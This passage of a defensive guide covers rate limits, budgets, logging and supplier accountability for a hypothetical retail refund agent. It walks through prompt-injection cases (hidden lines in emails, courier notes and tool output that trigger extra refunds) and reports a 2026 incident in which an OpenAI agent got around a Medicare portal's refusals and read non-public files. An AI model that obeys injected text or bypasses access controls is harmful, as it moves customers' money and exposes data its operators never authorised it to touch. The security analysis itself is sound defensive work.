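The figure of 83 is only an illustration, and a payments API could have a much lower limit. But even a rate limit of ten requests per five minutes would allow $4,800 in refunds every hour until somebody noticed, whereas a budget would stop the refunds once they reached a set total.

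What the limit counts by, often called its key, matters as much as the number:

| Key | What the limit restrains | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | All traffic from one address | Agents behind one gateway share an address, so a faulty agent can use up the others' allowance |
| Credential | One agent or sub-agent | Each new credential brings a new allowance |
| User | All agents working for one employee | A service account that handles every claim counts as a single user, so a busy day looks like misuse |
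| Task | Everything done for one task, by any number of agents | Each new email may start a new task with a fresh budget |
| Customer receiving the money | Refunds to one person | An attacker may control many customer accounts |

Network addresses are the weakest basis for limiting outsiders' requests. *API 04:2023 — Unlimited Resource Consumption* warns that attackers can easily forge them and recommends tokens or device fingerprints instead. REC-API-16 suggests limits per user, service or network parameter, but does not mention tasks. To limit requests by task, the retailer's own software would have to give each task a number and attach it to every sub-agent's requests. As with a token for one order, the model must not choose the number.

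The right budget also depends on the size of the task. A $2,000 budget might suit an agent working through a night's claims, but $40 is right for a single claim for a cracked kettle.

A request limit can't stop a single harmful call, because the first request is always within the limit. One request can refund $500, send a parcel to a thief or delete a customer's record. One request may also contain many actions, as in OWASP's picture example. If the payments API accepted refunds in batches of 100, 83 requests could pay out $332,000.

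### Five things to limit

An organisation can cap quantities other than requests, such as model tokens. These are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually charge for them.

| Limit on | Works well against | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Overloaded servers, rapid loops | One costly call |
| Model tokens | Large bills from the model's provider | Costly actions that take little text: a $4,000 refund needs about as many tokens as a $40 one |
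| Money | Total losses, whichever agent causes them | Harm without a price, such as a leaked address |
| Number of steps | An agent that keeps working without finishing | Several refunds proposed in one step, or an agent that restarts with a new allowance |
| Irreversible actions | Repeated refunds, deletions and sent messages | Any action that nobody put on the list |

The retailer would need a combination of limits. A cap on steps and model tokens would keep a malfunctioning agent from running all night. A rule of one refund per claim, up to the order's price, would stop the ten refunds. A shared budget for all agents would limit the damage from an unforeseen attack.

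The cap on irreversible actions is the most useful of these for the refund agent and takes the most work. Someone has to go through every tool and decide which calls the retailer can undo. Even an order lookup can lead to irreversible harm, because the retailer can't recall personal data once the agent has emailed it to a stranger. A refund that times out may still have gone through, so it should count toward the cap until the payment company confirms that it failed.

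### Agents that do not stop

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for loops without an effective limit in 6,549 public Python projects built on eight agent frameworks. Their program traces each path by which an agent can return to the same costly step, including paths the framework creates that don't look like loops in the code. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole path. The program found 340 candidates, and a language model narrowed them to 74. Reviewers confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit in 47 projects.

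Retries without a cap accounted for 17 of the 68 loops, repeated tool calls for 16 and conversations between agents for 14. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the loops could exhaust an API budget. One loop was in an assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a blueprint. When the model returned an empty reply, the program added a message asking for a real answer and tried again, with no cap on attempts. Each attempt made the text longer, which made the next call more expensive.

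The affected projects are less than 1% of the sample. The true share may be higher, since the method misses agents that make no progress for reasons invisible in the code. But the researchers read code and did not observe failures in use, so the 68 cases are loops that could run indefinitely, and some may never have done so.

Most of the frameworks already offer a step limit, but developers leave it out, switch it off or put it in the wrong place. For example, the retailer might cap its agent at 20 steps but have a checking program that rejects bad draft replies and restarts the agent each time. The cap then applies to each attempt, and nothing limits the number of attempts. An auditor who saw only the "20 steps" setting would miss this.

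*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026, taken from public reports about 21 agent projects. In the largest, one user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. A wider catalogue of 110 entries also includes feature requests and gaps acknowledged by developers. Retry loops are the largest group in that catalogue, with 27 entries.

Khan searched for budget problems in projects likely to have them, and so makes no claim about how common they are. The ranking of causes is also uncertain, because Khan and a second reader agreed closely on each entry's type but much less on its cause. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.84 for type and 0.44 for cause.

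Khan also tested what happens when several sub-agents share a budget. If each one checks the balance before any of them has recorded its spending, they can all spend the same money. With $40 left, twelve refund agents could each see enough for a $40 refund and pay out $480 in total. Sub-agents without coordination overspent in all 30 of Khan's runs. Three coordinated versions, including an ordinary Python counter that admits one agent at a time, never overspent. Khan's own tool prevents code with this mistake from compiling, which protects against careless programmers but keeps to the budget no better than a correct counter.

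Budgets for model use are harder to set than budgets for refunds. The retailer knows the amount of a refund in advance and can deduct exactly $40 before the payment goes out, but nobody knows exactly what a model call will cost until the model has finished. Khan's program therefore reserves an estimate before each call. The default estimate was four to six times the real cost, so a strict budget could block work the company could afford. A nearly exact estimation method added roughly one to two seconds per call. Some models also produce hidden reasoning that providers bill for but that a cap on the visible answer does not limit.

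Attackers can run up costs, a tactic that *Persistent Billable State* (2026) calls "denial of wallet". Older attacks on language models used a single prompt to produce a very long answer, so the maximum answer length capped the cost. The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) instead uses text from a malicious MCP tool to draw the agent into a long chain of calls. The agent still completes its task, so a customer or tester who checks only the result would see nothing wrong.

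*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) treats the excess cost as harm even when the task succeeds. It assumes an attacker who controls documents, error messages or tool outputs, and who might return a huge result that the agent then carries through every later step. A customer could do this to the retailer by submitting a 200-page complaint. A size limit on incoming text and a token budget for each claim would both help, even if the complaint isn't recognised as an attack.

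### Choosing the numbers

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no numerical limits on requests, spending or steps, and has no technical rule requiring an organisation to cap them. The retailer sets its own risk criteria, so it could conform with a budget of $2,000, or with one of $20,000 if it had assessed and accepted the larger loss.

OWASP also counts a limit that is too low as a flaw. Agents are especially likely to hit such a limit because their work comes in bursts. An agent may look up forty orders in a few seconds and then do nothing for an hour.

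Suppose a faulty batch of kettles brings 300 valid claims in one morning. NIST's example rate limit would spread the refunds over about 18 minutes, and few customers would notice. The $2,000 budget would stop the agent after 50 refunds and leave 250 customers waiting for a person. Because the budget caps total refunds instead of only slowing them, it is both more effective against fraud and more disruptive to customers with valid claims.

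The retailer can keep the budget and still reduce the disruption. It could allow many order lookups but few refunds, since a burst of lookups costs little. When the budget runs out, a finance employee could check that the claims concern the same faulty kettle and release another $10,000. The software should also check the budget before the agent starts each claim. Otherwise the agent might pay a refund and then stop before telling the customer.

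The program around the model should also handle refused requests. If it passes a "too many requests" error to the model, the model may propose the same call again or look for another tool that does the same thing. It is safer for the program to wait and resend the request itself, with a limit on the number of attempts.

A more ambitious approach is to stop an agent when its work is done instead of after a fixed number of steps. *AgentLoop* (2026) describes a system that turns a request into a list of items to settle and checks after each round whether the evidence settles them. The system then continues, writes an answer or stops. In tests on thousands of requests from three datasets, it cut token costs by up to 88.44% and the depth of the agent's loops by up to 76.85%. These are the largest reductions, measured against expensive alternatives, so typical savings are probably smaller.

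This completion test works well against wasted work and might let the retailer set looser step limits for honest claims, but it is weaker against fraud. If the hidden line in the customer's email adds ten refunds to the list to settle, the task is not complete until the agent has paid all ten. *AgentLoop* uses a budget check alongside its completion test, and the retailer would need one too.

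## Monitoring, logging and response

Limits reduce the damage a faulty agent can do, but someone still has to notice the fault, find its cause and prevent it from happening again. ISO/IEC 42001 mostly covers what an organisation does with the results of monitoring, while SP 800-228 covers how to collect them. Neither specifies everything the retailer would need to explain a wrong refund.

| Task | ISO/IEC 42001 | SP 800-228 |
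|---|---|---|
| Know which APIs are running | No specific rule | REC-API-4 and 8: an inventory with owners and live traffic data |
| Choose what to measure | Clause 9.1: decide what to monitor, how, and when to analyse the results | REC-API-18: traffic, errors, delays and the results of policy checks |
| Watch the system in use | A.6.2.6: define what operation needs, including monitoring, repairs and updates | REC-API-18, 21 and 22 |
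| Keep logs | A.6.2.8: decide when the system keeps event logs, at least while it is in use | Four minimum fields |
| Stop a harmful caller | No specific rule | REC-API-17 and 26: block a user, address, request or session |
| Remove the cause | Clause 10: correct the failure, deal with the consequences, act on the cause and check that the fix worked | No equivalent process |

### Finding the APIs

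A gateway can log only the requests that pass through it, so monitoring depends on knowing which APIs exist. Number 9 on the OWASP list, improper inventory management, covers APIs that an organisation has lost track of. In REC-API-4, Chandramouli and Butcher recommend a central inventory that includes "shadow" APIs, which nobody registered, and "zombie" APIs, which the organisation meant to retire. Each entry should have a specification, an owner and data on traffic and errors. They also recommend regular scans for unlisted APIs and a plan for retiring old versions. In REC-API-8, they recommend comparing live traffic with the declared specifications.

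Suppose the retailer replaced its internal refund API last year, and the new version allows only one refund per order. The old version still runs because a warehouse program needs it, and a developer connects the agent's MCP server to it by mistake. The agent's refunds now bypass the one-refund limit and may not appear in the new gateway's log. Comparing traffic with the API inventory would show refund requests reaching an API that only the warehouse program should call.

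The retailer could make the same comparison with the list of external actions that Nannini and colleagues recommend for each agent. Any call not on the list needs an explanation. If the agent never calls a tool that is on the list, the retailer can probably remove its permission to use that tool.

### Reconstructing a wrong refund

Chandramouli and Butcher set a minimum of four log fields: a timestamp, a client ID, the status of the request or response, and an endpoint identifier. If the hidden line in the customer's email leads the agent to pay ten refunds at night, the log begins like this:

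| Timestamp | Client | Endpoint | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07 | refund-agent | create refund | success |
| 02:14:08 | refund-agent | create refund | success |
| 02:14:09 | refund-agent | create refund | success |

The retailer can tell from these lines when the refunds happened, which software requested them and how many the API accepted. It can't tell which orders they were for, how much it paid or who received the money. The payments company's records could supply the amounts, but they would not explain why the agent made the calls. The same ten lines could appear in any of these cases:

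- Ten customers sent valid claims about the same faulty kettle.
- One customer's email contained a hidden instruction.
- An employee told the agent to clear a backlog and attached the wrong list of orders.
- A developer edited the prompt that evening, and the agent began to refund customers' earlier orders as well.

The right response differs in each case, from doing nothing to restoring the old prompt.

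REC-API-18 goes well beyond the minimum by recommending logs, metrics, distributed traces and a count of the requests that each type of policy check allowed or refused. A distributed trace gives a request an identifier that each service passes on, so that an engineer can follow the request's path. But an agent makes several separate requests for one claim. The task number required for a per-task budget could link them if the retailer's program also attached it to every model call.

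### Fields to add

The retailer could add these fields to link a refund to its cause:

| Field | What it helps to establish | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Task number | Which calls belong to the same claim | The retailer's software assigns it, not the model |
| Delegating person or account | For whom the agent acted | Keep the whole chain if one agent passes work to another |
| Tool arguments | Which order the agent refunded, and how much | Record the values actually sent, not the model's summary |
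| Source of the instruction | Which emails, documents and tool outputs the model had read | Store a reference to the exact version |
| Approval | Who approved the call, and when | Record what the approval screen showed |
| Versions | Which model, prompt and tool descriptions were in use | Record them at the time of the call |

The source of the instruction is the hardest of these to establish. A log can show that the hidden line was in the input, but not that it caused the refunds. The model's own explanation is weak evidence, because it is also generated text.

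A better method is to replay the claim with a dummy payments API, using the original email in some runs and removing the suspicious line in others. The retailer would run each version several times because agents vary between runs. If the agent proposed ten refunds in 18 of 20 runs with the line and in none of 20 without it, the line would almost certainly be the cause. This works only if the retailer has kept the tool outputs and can restore the same model, prompt and settings.

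Current tools only partly support this. In *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, Quessadda-Vial (2026) compares five commercial and open-source platforms that developers use to monitor language-model applications. All five record execution traces and prompt versions, but only LangSmith fully supports replaying a run. The other four support it partially. None offers an immutable baseline, which is a fixed record of all the prompts, models, tools and policies that made up the agent at a given time. A retailer might therefore have a complete trace of the ten refunds and the current prompt, but no reliable record of the tool descriptions in use that night.

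Quessadda-Vial, who works for the consulting firm PwC, proposes treating each of these parts as a separately versioned item with recorded links to the others. A change then spreads along the links. In a simplified version with three levels (0 for approved, 1 for needs review and 2 for blocked), each item takes the highest level among its own and those passed on to it:

new level = max(current level, levels passed on by the items it depends on)

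If an MCP server changes a tool's description, the tool's level rises, and so do the levels of the agents that use it. Levels never fall during the calculation, so for *n* items it stops after at most 2*n* increases. The paper shows that the process in its full model also always ends and reaches a single result.

To test the design, Quessadda-Vial wrote a Python implementation and translated configurations from three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK) into the common format. The translated configurations kept the information needed to trace dependencies and the effects of changes. This is evidence that one record format can cover different frameworks, but it doesn't show that such records help investigators find the cause of a wrong refund, or find it faster.

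A formal standard for AI system logging, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, is also in draft. Nannini and colleagues list it among the draft standards that support the EU AI Act. A related European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight under Articles 12 to 14 of the Act, but its detailed content was still confidential in early 2026. These articles apply to high-risk systems, and an ordinary refund agent is not one. The retailer could still use the standards as a checklist once they are finished, but until then it has to choose its own log fields.

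### Privacy and storage

The log fields that best explain a refund are also the most intrusive. A complaint may mention an illness or a divorce, and the tool outputs contain names and addresses. Nannini and colleagues list the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, among the rules that apply to a customer-service agent, because queries and orders contain personal data. Copying that data into a log gives an attacker another place to find it.

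REC-API-25 recommends masking sensitive data in logs. If the retailer masks every order number as "****", it can't tell ten refunds on ten orders from ten refunds on one order. Replacing each number with a consistent code would preserve that distinction, and a small group of investigators could hold the key for recovering the numbers. The retailer could also log a reference to the stored email instead of a copy, as long as it keeps the email until the period for disputing a refund has passed.

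Storage is a smaller problem for this retailer. The simplest way to log an agent is to save the model's whole input at every step, which stores the same text many times over. If the input starts at *p* kilobytes and grows by *s* at each step, saving it in full for *n* steps takes:

*n* × *p* + *s* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Saving only what each step adds takes:

*p* + *s* × (*n* − 1)

If an agent's input starts at 20 kB and grows by 4 kB per step, logging the full input at every step of a five-step claim takes 140 kB. Logging only what is new at each step takes 36 kB. At 300 claims a day, the full logs take about 15 GB a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. A 50-step task would take 5,900 kB in full but only 216 kB without repetition, so companies with long-running agents have more reason to avoid duplicates. For the retailer, privacy is a stronger reason than storage to delete old logs.

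### From logs to alerts

Nobody reads 300 traces a day, so software has to pick out the ones worth reading. REC-API-21 recommends labeling each field to monitor the flow of sensitive data, and possibly blocking large flows. The retailer's gateway could count how many home addresses the agent retrieves for each claim and stop the agent if the number rises from one to fifty. This would catch a leak of customer data but not the ten refunds, which don't require addresses.

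In REC-API-22, Chandramouli and Butcher extend scanning from individual responses to behaviour across a whole session, particularly for APIs that expose generative AI. The retailer would have to apply this to its agent as an API caller, treating all the calls for one claim as a session so that ten refunds in one session would stand out.

General anomaly detectors may raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose one claim in 3,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 2% of honest claims. In ten days the retailer handles 3,000 claims:

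real alerts = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

false alerts = 2,999 × 0.02 ≈ 60

About one alert in 68 is real, so employees would soon stop taking the alerts seriously. A narrow rule, such as flagging any second refund to the same customer within a month, would probably produce fewer false alarms and give employees a clear question to answer.

A sudden rise in refused requests is another good signal. The agent may be trying to work around a limit, or its token may have expired. REC-API-23 recommends vague error codes, so that a caller can't tell a missing order from one it isn't allowed to see. The retailer should still record the exact reason for each refusal in a log the agent can't read.

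An alert also has to arrive before the damage is done. The agent can make ten calls in seconds, so emailing a manager who starts work at nine would be too slow. The alert could instead automatically suspend the agent's access to refunds and leave order lookups running. A false alarm would then delay some refunds without stopping all customer service.

### Stopping the agent and correcting the cause

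REC-API-17 recommends being able to block individual callers by credential or network address. Blocking the refund agent's credential stops the attack but also stops every valid refund. Blocking the customer would be more precise, but the payments API can't do this if the agent calls it through a service account, because the request does not identify the customer. In that case, the retailer's own software has to use the task number to stop the claim.

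REC-API-26 recommends blocking specific harmful requests, but for APIs that expose generative AI it recommends blocking the entire session. This suits an agent because the hidden line in the suspicious email stays in the model's input after the gateway refuses one call, so the next proposed call may be just as harmful. The retailer should end the session, keep its records and start again without the email. It should also check for refunds already in progress, because ending the session does not cancel them.

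Besides recovering the $400, the retailer then has to follow Clause 10, which requires it to find the cause, check whether similar failures exist, correct them and confirm that the correction worked. Adding "ignore instructions in emails" to the prompt would be a weak correction. A limit of one refund per claim, enforced by the retailer's software, would be stronger. The retailer could test the limit by replaying the original attack and several variations. It should also search older logs for the same pattern, because similar emails may have arrived earlier.

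Clause 10 concerns nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement. If the retailer never wrote down that an email about one order justifies only one refund, staff could record the ten refunds as an unfortunate result of a system working as specified. Monitoring therefore includes clearly defining a wrong refund.

### The Medicare breach

A breach of an Australian government website in 2026 shows how these controls can fail on both the agent's side and the website's side. During an internal OpenAI test, an agent looking for information about public spending on medicine gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. Unlike the refund agent, it was not authorised to access the system. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

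Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct the response. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (still 18 June in California) | The agent reaches non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
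| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

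OpenAI had the records it needed to find the breach, but found it only when it reviewed them later. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company began an extensive review of its agents' behaviour after they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Clause 10 requires this kind of search for similar failures. Live monitoring that flagged the agent's actions in June could have revealed the breach almost two months earlier.

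Reviewing old logs on this scale is also expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and that it used its own models for much of the review, running them on around 7,000 dedicated processors. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

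Services Australia did not detect the breach before the email arrived. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the inquiry that it might never have been discovered without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach. The government published the resulting review's recommendations on 10 November but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders still do not know the technical reason the systems missed it.

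Albanese said that the portal had refused some of the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks. A log of refused requests, as in REC-API-18, might have shown one caller probing the site. But the agent needed no account or password, so the log's client field may have held little more than a network address. The agency's staff later used its logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. That check matters because the first assurance about patient data came from the company responsible for the breach.

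An inventory alone would probably not have prevented the breach, because the agency knew about the portal, an old system still in public use. The government has since asked for the portal's data to move to a newer site and, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026), ordered departments to review the security of outdated systems. Chandramouli and Butcher's advice to plan the retirement of old APIs fits this case better than their advice to search for unknown ones.

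The delay in notification is harder to excuse than the slow discovery. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI took at least 29 days after documenting the breach to tell Services Australia, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon later told the inquiry that the company should have notified those affected much sooner, even with partial information. The facts did keep changing, as the government first named three other websites that the agent might have used, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government sites in total. Even so, an early warning followed by corrections would have served the agency better than a late, incomplete one.

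The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for about 35 hours. Services Australia then rated the incident "low" in impact, which was reasonable for the data involved. But the rating may have slowed escalation because it barely reflected how unusual the intruder was. A company that uses agents could add a separate trigger to its incident plan for any unauthorised access by an agent, whatever data it reads.

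Australia has not settled its future AI reporting rules. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* presents the requirement as more certain, saying that AI companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

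The retailer can set its own deadlines now, in the same plan that covers notices to customers under A.8. If its agent gets into another company's system, the retailer might send that company a first warning within 24 hours, giving the time, the affected system and the agent's network address, and a fuller account within a week. The retailer's API inventory already needs an owner for each entry. For outside services, the inventory could also list a security contact who answers at weekends.

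## Who can apply each control in custom, third-party and hybrid deployments

A security contact at an outside company can help only if that company is able to stop the calls in question, which depends on who runs which part of the agent. The refund agent could take three forms:

- Custom. The retailer runs a copy of a language model on its own servers and writes the program, the prompt and the connections to email, orders and payments.
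- Third-party. A supplier builds the agent and runs it on the supplier's servers. The retailer gives it access to email and orders and fills in a settings page.
- Hybrid. The retailer writes the program and the prompt, but uses a supplier's model over the internet and ready-made connectors, such as MCP servers, that other companies run.

The payments company is a separate business in all three deployments. The table shows a likely division of control, which a contract or a product's settings could change.

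| Control | Custom | Third-party | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Retailer sets them for every tool | Supplier sets them inside the agent; retailer decides which accounts and data to open to it | Retailer sets them in its own systems; connector companies decide how much access their connectors request |
| Limits on requests and refunds | Retailer | Supplier, unless refunds pass through the retailer's own API | Retailer for calls from its program; model supplier caps use of the model |
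| Logs | Retailer holds all but the payments company's | Supplier holds prompts and tool calls; retailer sees only calls to its own APIs | Retailer holds prompts and proposed calls; connector companies hold the record of what their software did next |
| Changes to the model and prompt | Retailer | Supplier | Retailer changes the prompt; model supplier changes the model |
| Stopping the agent | Retailer switches off the program | Supplier switches it off; retailer can withdraw its access | Retailer switches off the program, but connector companies' tokens work until someone revokes them |
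| Who sees an incident first | Retailer, if it monitors the agent | Supplier for a fault that affects many clients; retailer or its customers for a few wrong refunds | Often the company that runs the part that failed |

### Responsibility without the power to act

Customers will complain to the retailer whichever type of agent it chooses, but the retailer can't always fix the problem. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents on accountability, sorts the parties around a language model into four groups. Providers supply the model, integrators add the prompts, tools and interfaces, deployers run the system and set its policy, and overseers supervise. For a custom agent, the retailer is both integrator and deployer, and nobody else can alter its copy of the model. For a bought agent, the supplier does the integration,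 so it makes most of the important decisions, under a single contract with the retailer.

Controls are harder to apply to the hybrid agent. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers change models, safety layers and built-in instructions after release, so the system that someone inspected may not be the one running a week later. Suppose the model supplier releases an update and the refund agent starts approving claims that it used to pass to a person, although the retailer hasn't changed its prompt or tools. The head of customer service owns the agent in the retailer's register but can't restore the old model. The model supplier could, but it has never seen the retailer's refund policy and may not regard the change as a fault. The retailer can only lower the refund limit, rewrite the prompt or switch the agent off.

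The number of relationships also grows. A retailer, a model supplier, a connector company and a payments company form six pairs, only three of which include the retailer. If the connector company and the payments company disagree about whether a refund went through, the retailer may have no right to see what either told the other.

Chaturvedi and colleagues write that deployments routinely lack a named accountable party, a record of how an output was produced, and a way to get errors corrected. They make this claim in the introduction to their review and give no figure for how common the problem is, but it fits the hybrid case well because each company can truthfully say that it ran its own part correctly.

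### Suppliers and customers in Annex A

ISO/IEC 42001 covers these relationships in its A.10 controls. They aim to keep accountability clear when third parties take part in an AI system's life cycle, according to *ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.10 Explained* (Edwards, 2024), a compliance vendor's guide. Under the central control, A.10.2, an organisation must ensure that it has allocated responsibilities between itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties (Aviso Consultancy, *Allocating responsibilities*).

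A contract can satisfy A.10.2 on paper and still give a task to a company that has no means of doing it. For example, it might make the supplier responsible for excessive refunds when the refund limit is a box on the retailer's settings page. The retailer can avoid this by going through the tasks one at a time and asking who has the technical means. For the hybrid agent, the result might look like this:

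- The model changes. The model supplier gives 30 days' notice and keeps the old version available for that time, and the retailer reruns its tests.
- A tool description changes. The retailer's program blocks the tool until someone has read the new description.
- A thief obtains a token. The connector company revokes it within an hour and phones the retailer, at night if necessary.
- The agent pays a wrong refund. The retailer recovers the money, and the connector company hands over its log within two days.
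- The agent refuses a valid claim. The retailer deals with it alone, since no supplier knows the customer.

The standard sets none of these deadlines, and a small retailer is unlikely to get them from a large model supplier that offers everyone the same terms. A.10.3, on suppliers, helps here because it requires a process to ensure that what an organisation buys fits its own approach to responsible AI. If the model supplier won't promise notice of changes, the retailer could run its standard tests every night and suspend refunds when the results move outside the agreed range. If no such check can substitute for notice, the retailer can look for another supplier.

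Control A.10.4 requires an organisation to consider its customers' expectations and needs. It applies to both the supplier and the retailer here, because the retailer is the supplier's customer and the shopper is the retailer's. A supplier that has adopted the control should have considered whether its customers need the agent's logs to answer complaints. But the control only requires the supplier to consider that need, so the retailer should put access to the logs in the contract.

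A NIST mapping pairs A.10.2 with a provision in its AI Risk Management Framework on contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems. An ordinary refund agent may not count as high-risk, but the retailer still needs a plan. If the supplier suspends the agent on a Saturday to contain an attack on another client, someone at the retailer has to handle the weekend's claims.

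### Data and addresses from other companies

Number 10 on the OWASP list is unsafe consumption of APIs. OWASP considers an API at risk if it exchanges data with another service without encryption, fails to validate what it receives, follows redirects without checking them, or sets no limits on the size of responses and the time it waits for them.

The refund agent might query a courier's API to check whether a parcel arrived. The reply contains a status, such as "delivered" or "damaged", and a free-text note from the driver. Anyone who can write in that note can send text to the model. An attacker could add a line telling the agent to refund the recipient's last ten orders. That line would arrive over an encrypted connection from a company the retailer has used for years, and a check of the courier's identity would pass.

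The retailer can remove most of this risk by accepting only the five or six status values it expects and dropping the note before the model reads the reply. The model then lacks some useful information, such as "left with neighbour at number 12", but software could store the note for a human to read.

The company whose software receives the reply has to check it, which is the retailer for the custom agent and the supplier for the bought one. In the hybrid version, the connector company receives the courier's reply first, but the retailer's program still handles the text before sending it to the model. The retailer can therefore filter it again without the connector company's help.

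Number 7, server-side request forgery, concerns addresses instead of data. Suppose customers can send a link to a photograph of the damage, and the agent has a tool that downloads it. An attacker sends a link to an address that only machines inside the network can reach. A well-known target is a cloud provider's metadata service, which gives credentials to any program that requests them from the right machine. The tool fetches the address, and the agent may include the response in its reply to the attacker.

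The party at risk is the one whose server runs the agent's download tool. With a custom agent, this is the retailer, whose internal systems are exposed. With a third-party agent, it is the supplier, whose systems may also store other clients' tokens, so an attacker could use a complaint to one shop to reach another shop's data. With a hybrid agent, it could be either, and the retailer may have to ask the supplier which of them runs the tool.

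OWASP recommends running such downloads in an isolated part of the network, allowing only listed destinations and file types, refusing redirects, and not passing the raw response back to the caller. Customers store photographs on too many sites for a list of destinations to work well. The retailer could instead have customers upload the picture through its own form, so the agent would need no download tool.

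### The outgoing gateway

A buyer can keep control of the egress (outgoing) gateway even when it buys almost everything else. Chandramouli and Butcher describe this gateway for exchanging credentials. The retailer can use it to restrict which outside services the agent reaches, hold the payments credential, count refunds against a budget, record every call and cut the connection.

The gateway works best for the custom agent, because all of that agent's outside calls start in the retailer's systems. In the hybrid version, the gateway can monitor the call to a connector, but not what the connector does afterwards on another company's servers. If the connector holds its own credential for the payments API, it can send requests that bypass the retailer's gateway. The retailer should therefore keep the payments credential at the gateway wherever the connector allows it.

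A fully bought agent doesn't use the retailer's outgoing gateway, since its calls start at the supplier. The retailer can get around this by not giving the supplier any access to payments:

1. The retailer creates a small refund API of its own, with one operation, "refund this order".
2. The supplier's agent calls that API with a credential that the retailer issued and can withdraw.
3. The retailer's software checks the order, the earlier refunds and the budget.
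4. If the refund passes, the software sends it through the outgoing gateway to the payments company.

The supplier still controls the model, the prompt and the agent's logs, but the retailer now decides whether any money moves and has a record of each attempt. This takes some programming, which a company may have hoped to avoid by buying the agent.

Chandramouli and Butcher also note that internal programs often call a company's APIs directly, while outside callers usually pass through a gateway. The bought agent may therefore face stricter checks than a custom agent when it calls the retailer's order system, unless the retailer follows their advice to treat both alike.

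### Two incidents at suppliers

Drift, an AI chat agent for sales from the supplier Salesloft, connected to customers' Salesforce accounts, which store records of clients and support cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers it tracks as UNC6395 used compromised Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from those accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August 2025. The tokens gave the attackers access to the accounts, so they did not need to deceive the agent's model.

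Google analyst Austin Larsen told CyberScoop of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", and Google gave The Hacker News (2025) the same number. Reports often give this figure as the number of victims, but it may include organisations that lost no data.

The attackers were looking for ways into other systems, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that they searched the exported data for passwords, access keys and tokens. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service, among the targets. It adds that the attackers deleted their query jobs to make detection less likely.

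Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to Field Effect, a security company. Salesforce then disabled all its integrations with Salesloft. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* reports that the attackers had used these to read a small number of mailboxes on 9 August, and that Google revoked the tokens and switched off the connection.

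Several provisions from the API guidance apply, but different companies would have had to act on them:

| Provision | Who could apply it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage of tokens | Salesloft | Might have prevented the theft |
| Narrow permissions for each token (REC-API-12) | Customers and Salesforce, as far as Drift's functions allowed | Less data to export |
| Short-lived credentials (REC-API-11) | Salesforce and Salesloft | Little alone, because the thieves also had refresh tokens, which obtain new access tokens |
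| Accepting a token only from Salesloft's network addresses | Salesforce, or customers if its settings allowed it | Blocks a thief who connects from elsewhere |
| Alerts on bulk exports (REC-API-18 and 21) | Salesforce, and customers with access to its logs | Earlier detection |
| No passwords or keys in support cases | Customers | Fewer ways into other systems |

A gateway on the customer's outgoing traffic would not have helped, because the data went from Salesforce to the attackers without passing through the customer's network. A.10.3 might have helped if it had led customers to ask what access Drift had and whether Drift needed all of it. Salesloft, Salesforce and Google revoked Drift's access, but that couldn't undo the copying. An Amazon key that a customer had pasted into a support case kept working until that customer replaced it, and nobody else was likely to do so.

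The same problem arose without a contract in the 2026 Medicare breach, because Services Australia had not bought OpenAI's agent. A.10.2 mentions third parties, so a company using the standard could plan for harm to strangers, but the agency had no agreement with OpenAI to enforce. Only OpenAI could stop the agent, and it held the fullest record of the agent's actions, while only Services Australia could block outside access to the files.

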